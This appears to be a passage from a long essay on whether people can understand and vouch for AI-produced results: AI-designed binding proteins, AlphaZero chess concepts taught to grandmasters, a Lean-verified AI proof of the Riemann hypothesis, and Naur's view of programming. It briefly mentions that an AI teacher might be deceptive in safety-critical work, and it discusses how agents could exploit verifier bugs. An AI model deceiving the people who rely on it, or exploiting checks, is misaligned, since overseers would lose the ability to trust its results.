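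The requirement that people earn the skill is hard to meet when design is highly automated. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes BindCraft as needing minimal computational expertise, and Shanehsazzadeh suggests that laboratories with no expertise in computational protein design could run the Claude protocol. The people who revised that protocol over several test campaigns presumably learned a lot about designing binders. Someone who only types in the name of a target may get just as many binders but learn very little, and may not know what to change if none of the 30 designs work.

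### Why a second model is weaker evidence than a test

The Claude protocol averages the scores of three predictors. On an earlier set of 3,532 designs, the average separated binders from non-binders slightly better than the best single predictor did, scoring 0.66 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the three predictors are not fully independent. Two are versions of the same program, and developers train nearly all such predictors on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known protein structures. If the archive contains few examples of a certain kind of surface, all three may make the same mistakes about it.

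A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of candidates would bind, and a predictor passes 80% of those that would and 20% of those that would not. The share of binders among the candidates that pass is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

Suppose a second predictor with the same error rates also passes a candidate. If its errors are independent of the first predictor's, the chance that the candidate binds rises from 31% to 64%. If the second predictor repeats the first's answer half the time and is independent otherwise, the chance rises only to 40%. If it always repeats the answer, the chance stays at 31%.

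Using a predictor to guide the search makes the problem worse. BindCraft adjusts sequences step by step to raise AlphaFold2's confidence, so it may find sequences that score well because of the network's errors, much as the microwave search tends to pick layouts that its network scores too highly. Checking the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on protein complexes helps, but the two versions have a similar design and share much of their training data.

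A laboratory test can also be wrong, but usually for reasons unrelated to the models' errors. If a test detects 90% of binders and wrongly passes 2% of non-binders, a positive result raises the chance that a design binds from 31% to 95%. In the Anthropic study, one laboratory made the proteins without living cells, fixed them to a sensor and washed the target over them. The other used human cells to make each design attached to part of an antibody. One design for the Nipah virus gave a signal at the second laboratory, but it gave the same signal with an unrelated protein, and the first laboratory detected no signal. Shanehsazzadeh therefore counted the design as a non-binder. The two laboratories' own results agreed for 1,099 (89%) of the 1,235 designs that both measured.

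A count of successes can also overstate how well a method works when the designs share an origin. Eight of the twelve TNFα binders are variations on a single protein backbone, so they are weaker evidence that the method works on TNFα than eight unrelated binders would be.

### What a biochemist can vouch for

What a biochemist can responsibly tell others about a design depends on how far the testing has gone.

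| Evidence available | What the biochemist can vouch for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High scores from structure predictors | The design is worth making | Whether it binds at all |
| A binding signal at one laboratory | It probably binds under those conditions | Whether the method produced a false signal |
| Binding by two different methods, and none to an unrelated protein | It binds the target | Where it attaches, and whether that has any useful effect |
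| A measured structure of the two proteins together | Where and how it attaches | What it does in a living cell |
| Tests in cells and animals | Its effects in those tests | Whether it is safe and useful in people |

The best-tested Anthropic designs have reached the third row. For most of the targets where biochemists know which surface a natural partner uses, nearly all the designs were meant to bind that surface, so some of the binders may well block the partner. But Shanehsazzadeh did not test for this. A biochemist could vouch for these proteins as binders without understanding the networks that designed them, but could not yet call any of them a drug.

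The first row supports much less than a high score might suggest. Before the lab results, a biochemist would have had almost as much reason to expect binders among the 90 designs for MBP as among the 90 for VEGF-A. The laboratories found 54 binders for VEGF-A and none for MBP, although a known MBP binder worked in the same test.

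## Chess ideas from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Biochemists got binding proteins from the structure predictors without learning what makes a protein bind. Researchers rarely measure whether people have learned anything from an opaque system. One group tried to measure this in chess, where programs have long been stronger than people and researchers can always find another position to test a player on.

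AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its neural network still learned to represent many ideas that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

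### From network activity to chess puzzles

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and which side is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the sequence it rates best.

In each of the two layers the researchers used, the network represents a position as a list of 16,384 numbers. They represented a *concept* as a direction in the space of such lists, specified by 16,384 weights. A position's score for that concept is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

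To find a direction, the researchers took the line AlphaZero preferred and several lines its search had rejected, some of which branched off only after a move or two. They computed the smallest set of weights that ranked the preferred line above the rejected ones at every step. For example, if AlphaZero's plan was to gain space, a direction that tracks space would rank the lines this way. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the ranking. The method assumes that the network stores concepts as directions, so it misses any stored in another way.

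A direction found this way might apply to only one position. The researchers therefore collected other positions where the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from them. The earlier version chose the same best move as the later one in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

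To select for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its direction more accurately than the patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

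The novelty filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that many of the elements are familiar, but think the novelty lies in how and where AlphaZero combines them.

### Four players before and after study

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and had to find the best continuation. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to be used before or after study. According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for study. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions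 for the concepts, partly because generated explanations can fail.

| Player | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper prints the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

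The second set of positions was new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's answers. They applied something they had learned in an hour of study or during the test itself.

### Chance, practice and the answer key

The grandmasters solved a net total of only eleven more puzzles after being taught the concepts, and one player accounts for five of them. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to eleven puzzles cannot give an ordinary standard error below about 0.32. The gain is probably not pure luck, but the plausible range for the true average is at least 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

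A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group. All four players took the test, studied AlphaZero's lines and took the test again, so some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. They may also have learned only that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles, since their choices before study disagreed with AlphaZero's three times out of four. A player who concluded this would spend longer on strange moves and sometimes find the right one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players of this strength look for strange moves anyway.

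The researchers did run a control for the second network by training another copy of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy improved much less. However, the network trained on a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so some of what it learned was general.

The study could have included a useful comparison without recruiting more world champions, who are scarce. After the study phase, each player could also have solved puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores on those puzzles had risen just as much, the players would have learned to solve AlphaZero puzzles in general rather than the particular concepts.

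The experiment counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. That is reasonable for a chess program that beats everyone, but it would not be for the highway agency's AI system. The agency might train its engineers on the system's joints and the system's own assessments of them, then use the same system to mark a test on new joints. If the system were wrong about fatigue, engineers who had learned its mistake would get higher marks than those who hadn't. The agency would need an answer key from a fatigue laboratory.

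### Finding the move and explaining it

In one puzzle, the grandmaster brought out a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop further up the board to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade of nine points for six, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing.

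That last sentence came from the researchers and answers a what-if question. The player's published comment is about another puzzle for the same concept, in which AlphaZero made a quiet queen move. The player wrote that the move kept out a black knight, protected a pawn and prepared the later advance of a different pawn, an advance the player called "not natural". Most players would leave that pawn where it is because it stands in front of White's own king.

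The comment agrees with the part of AlphaZero's plan that it covers, but it doesn't mention that the line continues for six moves after the pawn advance and gives up a knight. The player had also already seen the line. Hills's list of abilities includes following a plan and putting it in one's own words, but these are easier than giving the reason in a new case. On the puzzles for this concept, the same player went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

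Nobody has said clearly what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit many chess positions, and they admit that the exact common element is not immediately clear. They also measured how the concept relates to ones that people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which roughly indicate what the concept involves but do not define it.

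Schut and colleagues say in the preprint that they marked a right move with wrong reasoning as incorrect. They also describe puzzles where a player mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so some of the failures were errors of judgement about a move the player had seen. But AlphaZero doesn't output reasons for its moves, so the researchers could only compare the players' reasoning with its lines of play. They have also kept the individual answers private to protect the players, so other people can't check how much of the reasoning behind a solved puzzle was correct.

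The result fits Stuart's pragmatic understanding best, because the players worked to acquire a skill and could then use it on positions they had not seen. On Hills's account, solving new cases also counts somewhat toward understanding. But a player who picks a queen move because it resembles AlphaZero's moves, or for a false reason, reaches the right conclusion without the reason it is right, and so lacks understanding-why.

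The experiment is less informative about the other accounts. De Regt asks whether someone can recognise consequences without exact calculation, but the players had about ten minutes per puzzle and presumably spent much of it calculating. Khalifa would want them to have compared rival explanations, but while they saw why AlphaZero's line was good, they could not test their own move against AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies, so that players can find out why their own choice was worse.

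Examples alone may have been enough because these players already understood chess very well. The researchers chose them for that reason and expect that other people might need a different kind of teaching. A club player who saw the same queen sacrifice would probably learn only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen, without understanding why.

### Later experiments on learning from machines

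Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment, but *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger controlled study of a simpler task. In it, 1,155 paid participants chose ten moves through small networks whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept a few small losses early, because these led to links worth 400 points each. People hate to do this, and in groups without machines only one of 600 participants discovered this strategy.

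Another 15 groups had three machine players in the first of their five generations and none after that. Each later participant chose someone from the previous generation, watched replays of that player's moves and copied them. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. People solved only networks they had not seen before, so they must have learned a rule.

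The researchers asked participants to describe their strategy in writing, but did not pass these descriptions on to later participants. In the groups that had started with machines, about 30 to 50% of people in each later generation wrote that one should accept losses, compared with almost nobody in the other groups. Many people had therefore worked out an explicit rule just from watching moves, which the grandmaster study could not show. But this rule is simple enough to state in one sentence. AlphaZero's plans look more like the strategies tested in pilot experiments that required long and precise sequences of moves, which were too complex for participants to learn and pass on.

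Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision making*, an analysis of 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, found that professionals made significantly better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman programs arrived, though the timing does not prove that the programs caused all of this. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. By this measure, professionals' games have become more like those of strong programs, but this shift began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat a top professional. It is also impossible to tell from game records alone whether a player understands a new move or has memorised it.

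Other researchers have tried to get explanations in words. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports that verbal descriptions of a chess engine's strategies were useful to both human players and language models. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a small language model that plays at grandmaster level and explains its moves, but they had other language models judge the explanations, which does not show whether a person would learn from them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should act as a teacher, adapting to what the student already knows, and that success should be measured by how well the student understands. They consider this less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the teacher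 might be deceptive.

Researchers can also test the explanation, rather than the person, on new cases. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why the chess engine Stockfish rates one move above another. Each answer had to be a feature that a computer can check for, such as an advanced pawn. They showed the models four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the worse one. They then checked the feature on 24 other positions, including some where a player had made the better move but later lost the advantage.

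Most of the answers failed. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated one set of examples perfectly, but was still true after the advantage had gone. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% on a score where 100% means a feature is right about every new position. It reached 29.6% after building a collection of features and testing them on 200,000 positions. Even a high score would not show that Stockfish chose its move because of the feature, since the test only measures whether the feature is associated with good positions.

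Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players and asked which one better explained why a position was good. The players chose the higher-scoring explanation 61% of the time (95% confidence interval 50 to 72%). This rose to 78% on questions where all the players who answered agreed. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time.

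## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The grandmasters accepted AlphaZero's moves because it wins, and nobody could check its reasons. A mathematical proof consists of steps that follow fixed rules, so a computer can check every step, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, mathematicians used this kind of check to confirm that an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although none of them yet understood it.

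### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is only about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion cannot exceed about 1.1 million and never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as the best possible control over the count.

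Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At *s* = 2 the sum is π²/6, about 1.645, and at *s* = 1 it grows without limit. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) illustrates Euler's discovery that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime, which is why it carries information about primes.

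Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds an error to the estimated count of primes, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster the error grows. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½. Since they are symmetric around that line, the errors stay smallest if the hypothesis is true.

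People had already computed more than ten trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line. No radio chip will ever pass that many tests, but a single exception among the infinitely many remaining zeros would have made the hypothesis false.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Authors must spell out every definition and inference in that language. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, does the checking. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

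On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

Alpöge released no paper with the proof. The announcement gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Alpöge had guided the early approach but admitted to not yet having mastered much of the mathematics in the finished argument.

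Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed every check on November 26. Its theorem statements are identical to those in the original, so nobody had to work out again what the code was meant to prove. The group also posted an edition for readers, about four times as long as the compact one.

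### The four checks

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the original proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on the blog Xena on November 12 (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

The first criterion is that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. People have to judge this, because a program can compare one formal statement with another but not with what mathematicians mean. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. This made the judgment easier and safer, since nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

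The code also has to compile, which means Lean processes all of it without errors. Checking this requires a large computer but no knowledge of number theory. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Compiling is not enough, because Lean lets authors add their own assumptions or leave a marked gap in a proof. A simple command lists every assumption a proof relies on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms.

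The code also has to prove the intended statement. In October, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counted about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, whose code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have been misled. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing just the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

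Finally, the kernel might have a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a false disproof of another famous conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated independent checker, because each had a different bug. The Lean developers fixed the kernel bug within days. People therefore ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on the Riemann proof. Sutherland reports that one of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

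Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, the developers made a second version in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

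Claude wrote con-leche, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude to run their checks. Claude's opinion of the proof plays no part in the result, though the arrangement looks a little like screening AlphaFold's proteins with another version of AlphaFold. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, the official kernel had to accept con-leche's own proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

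The compiling, the comparison of statements and the final checking all ran without anyone understanding why the hypothesis is true, but people needed to understand Lean well enough to know how a false proof might get through and which checks would catch it.

### The part a person has to read

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes up two lines. Here it is clause by clause.

| Lean | Meaning | Why the clause matters |
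|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, | If *s* could only be a real number, the statement would miss every zero that matters |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if zeta is zero at *s*, | With some other function here, the statement might be trivial |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, | Without this clause the statement would be false |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, | Zeta has no true value at 1 |
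| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½ | This is the line on which the zeros must lie |

The trivial zeros come from the formula that extends zeta to negative numbers:

ζ(*s*) = 2ˢ πˢ⁻¹ sin(π*s*/2) Γ(1 − *s*) ζ(1 − *s*)

At −2 the sine is zero and the other factors are finite, so zeta is zero. The same happens at every negative even number. These zeros don't have real part ½, so the hypothesis has to exclude them. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the clause uses *n* + 1 to avoid excluding *s* = 0 as well. The sine is also zero there, but ζ(1) is infinite, and the two combine to give ζ(0) = −½.

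The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. A textbook can leave zeta undefined at 1, but Mathlib's zeta has a value there, with no mathematical significance. If that value were 0, the number 1 would count as a zero off the critical line, and the hypothesis would fail for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.98, so the exclusion is unnecessary, but it saves readers from having to look the value up.

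Even the last clause could go wrong, because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, which would make 1/2 equal 0. Here the real part of *s* is a real number, so 1/2 means an ordinary half. A number theorist who had never used Lean might not think to check this, and a programmer might not know why −2 is an exception.

Mistakes that make a statement too strong are usually less dangerous than mistakes that make it too weak. If Mathlib's statement had not excluded the trivial zeros, it would have been false, and nobody could have proved it without exploiting a bug. But if someone had written `ℂ` instead of `ℕ` in the third clause, the clause would have excluded every zero, because every complex number is −2(*n* + 1) for some complex *n*. The formal statement would then have been trivially true, and a proof a few lines long would have compiled and passed all the checkers. A reviewer with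 only a few minutes should spend them looking for ways the statement might be too weak.

The reader also has to know what the names refer to. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, warn that anyone can define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full Lean formalization of a condition equivalent to the hypothesis. Within minutes, another user pointed to a line labelled as a stub for the zeta function, which is a placeholder that programmers use until they write the real code. A placeholder that always returned 1, for example, would have no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true of it.

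Mathlib's definition of zeta is fairly technical, but a mathematician can test it without following every detail. Mathlib includes proofs that its zeta equals the familiar sum wherever the real part of *s* is above 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. This is similar to recognising a device by its characteristic behaviour, as de Jong and De Haro suggest, except that here the two properties identify the function completely.

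In Sutherland's files, the five theorem statements and the parts of Mathlib they depend on contain 51,692 declarations, compared with about 1.47 million in the whole proof. Nobody has to read most of these 51,692 either, because many are proofs that the kernel checks. Few designs have a requirement this short that experts agreed on before the design existed.

### What certification settles

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". For example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime in 1976, but the guarantee that it is always right depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about the proof's 17 million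 lines.

For uses like this, the certification is as good an assurance as people are ever likely to get. It covers every zero and does not depend on the reputation of Alpöge or Claude. But it does not explain why the zeros lie on the line. While the checks were running, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that nobody yet understood the proof's many steps. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill told the magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

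De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They think proofs are special because a reader can, at least in principle, go through the argument alone and so have a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. Duede's earlier defence of opaque AI in science does not remove this objection, because it relied on scientists justifying the result by other means. Here the proof is the justification, and people cannot follow it.

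Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through many cases. No mathematician could realistically have read them all, as Enayat (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem therefore rested partly on an experiment, in which a machine had run a program and produced a certain output. He compared this to a community of mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

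Tymoczko seems right that the four-colour proof has an experimental element, and the Riemann proof has one too. Anyone who accepts its certification believes that particular computers worked properly in November 2026. But mathematicians ran the proof through programs they had separate grounds for trusting, and others repeated the experiment, so their acceptance did not depend on Claude's word. Similarly, Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant in 2005 to check the entire argument for the four-colour theorem, so people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's own programs.

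Enayat also discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that people can reproduce it and recognise it as the same proof, however long it is. The Riemann proof allows a strange version of this, because Sutherland published a digital fingerprint of the 62-gigabyte proof file. Anyone who generates a file with the same fingerprint can be confident of having reproduced the same proof, even without taking in any of it.

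A human-written proof released the same day complicates De Toffoli and Duede's argument. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and that it was looking good so far. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

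Those reports do not show that Masullo's approach fails. But most people who were hopeful about the draft had to rely on Conrad's judgement, since very few could have checked 940 pages of advanced number theory. In practice they depended more on another person's word for the readable proof than for the unreadable one. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians often have to trust one another outside their own fields. Their requirement that a proof be intelligible makes more sense as a description of what mathematicians want than as a test of whether a theorem is true.

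Yehuda Rav, whom Enayat also discusses, imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because the methods and connections people discover while proving theorems are worth more than knowing which statements are true. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

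Not understanding the proof also makes it harder to extend. Alpöge's theorem covers zeta and the Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians have conjectured the same thing about many other functions, including those that come from elliptic curves. Someone who understood the proof could say whether the method is likely to work for those functions or what would have to change, which can't be learned from the certificate.

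### From a proof to a theory

Three months before the proof appeared, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human could explain. Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages. In the past, the same people usually did several of these stages together, so mathematicians rarely had to say which one they valued.

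| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone produces a proof | Alpöge released it on November 20 |
| Verification | People or programs establish that it is correct | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on November 21 |
| Exposition | Someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow | Partial drafts and the first lectures |
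| Acceptance | Mathematicians digest it, referee it and use it in their own work | Barely begun |
| Canonical theory | Textbooks present the result in its natural form, with the right proof | Years away, most likely |

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. Early proofs are often clumsy, and later mathematicians find more natural ones and connect them to the rest of the subject. Tao adds that AI systems learned their mathematics largely from the results of this process. If these systems produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, each later stage will develop a backlog.

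Exposition of the Riemann proof has moved quickly but is far from complete. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide concentrates on the original zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over prime powers, together with two further estimates that the guide proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. A number theorist who reads the guide can see the outline of the argument and where the main difficulty is, but would still have to rely on the code for the hardest part.

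Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows how much they want an explanation, but it doesn't show how much anyone can explain yet.

The certification does not cover any of these explanations. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, does not match the written proof. The Riemann proof did not have this problem at first because it had no written version. Now that people are writing guides with AI, a guide might describe a plausible route to the theorem that differs from the one in the code. Readers will need to check the guide against the Lean code or prove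 the steps themselves.

Tao also worries that AI-written exposition can make the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. Rubinstein's thirteen unproved hypotheses are useful partly because they show readers what the guide has not explained.

Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This view need not conflict with the certification, because the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the proof's correctness and said they looked forward to people explaining its new ideas. Under Tao's rule, Alpöge could reasonably have released the code for others to check, but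 the proof would not yet be ready for a journal.

### A counterexample people can check by hand

A short result can also be poorly understood, as with the Jacobian conjecture, which AI also settled in 2026. The length of the Riemann hypothesis proof therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of understanding.

The conjecture is about maps given by polynomial formulas, such as the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map's Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from its partial derivatives, is 1 everywhere, so the map can be reversed near every point. It can also be reversed as a whole, by subtracting *y*². The conjecture held that every polynomial map of complex space that can be reversed near every point can also be reversed as a whole.

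Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can check it by computing the determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and showing that the map sends two different points to the same point, which means the map cannot be reversed. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) says that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand, but that it is much harder to see where it came from. Nobody has to trust a computer to check it, so it fully meets one of De Toffoli and Duede's demands. But someone who has done all the algebra may still not know why such a map exists, or whether a similar construction could work in two dimensions.

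Tao then posted what he called a "digestion" of the counterexample, meant to help people see how one might arrive at it. Tao thinks such work should receive more of the credit mathematicians now give for finding a proof first. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, points out that the digestion was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts, as Tao disclosed. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

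The comparison is unfair if Tao understood what the AI system wrote and could take the idea further, as an expert often can after a good briefing. Weinreich thinks people need to write the mathematics themselves to reach that point. One way to test whether they have reached it is to see what they can do without asking the AI system again. The novice cannot continue the game if one of the grandmasters leaves the room, but a mathematician who has understood the counterexample should be able to say which terms of the polynomials could change.

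## AI-written software approved by human reviewers

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which is a short requirement that will never change, most software has requirements that nobody has written down completely and that its owners keep changing. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that for this reason a programming team's main product is the understanding its members build up, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Naur called this understanding a *theory*, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

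A programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documentation. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and what the program leaves out. They can say why each part is the way it is. When the program must do something new, they can see how that resembles what it already does, and so where the change belongs.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group A gave them the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the documentation described at length the facilities they should have used. Group A spotted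 these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

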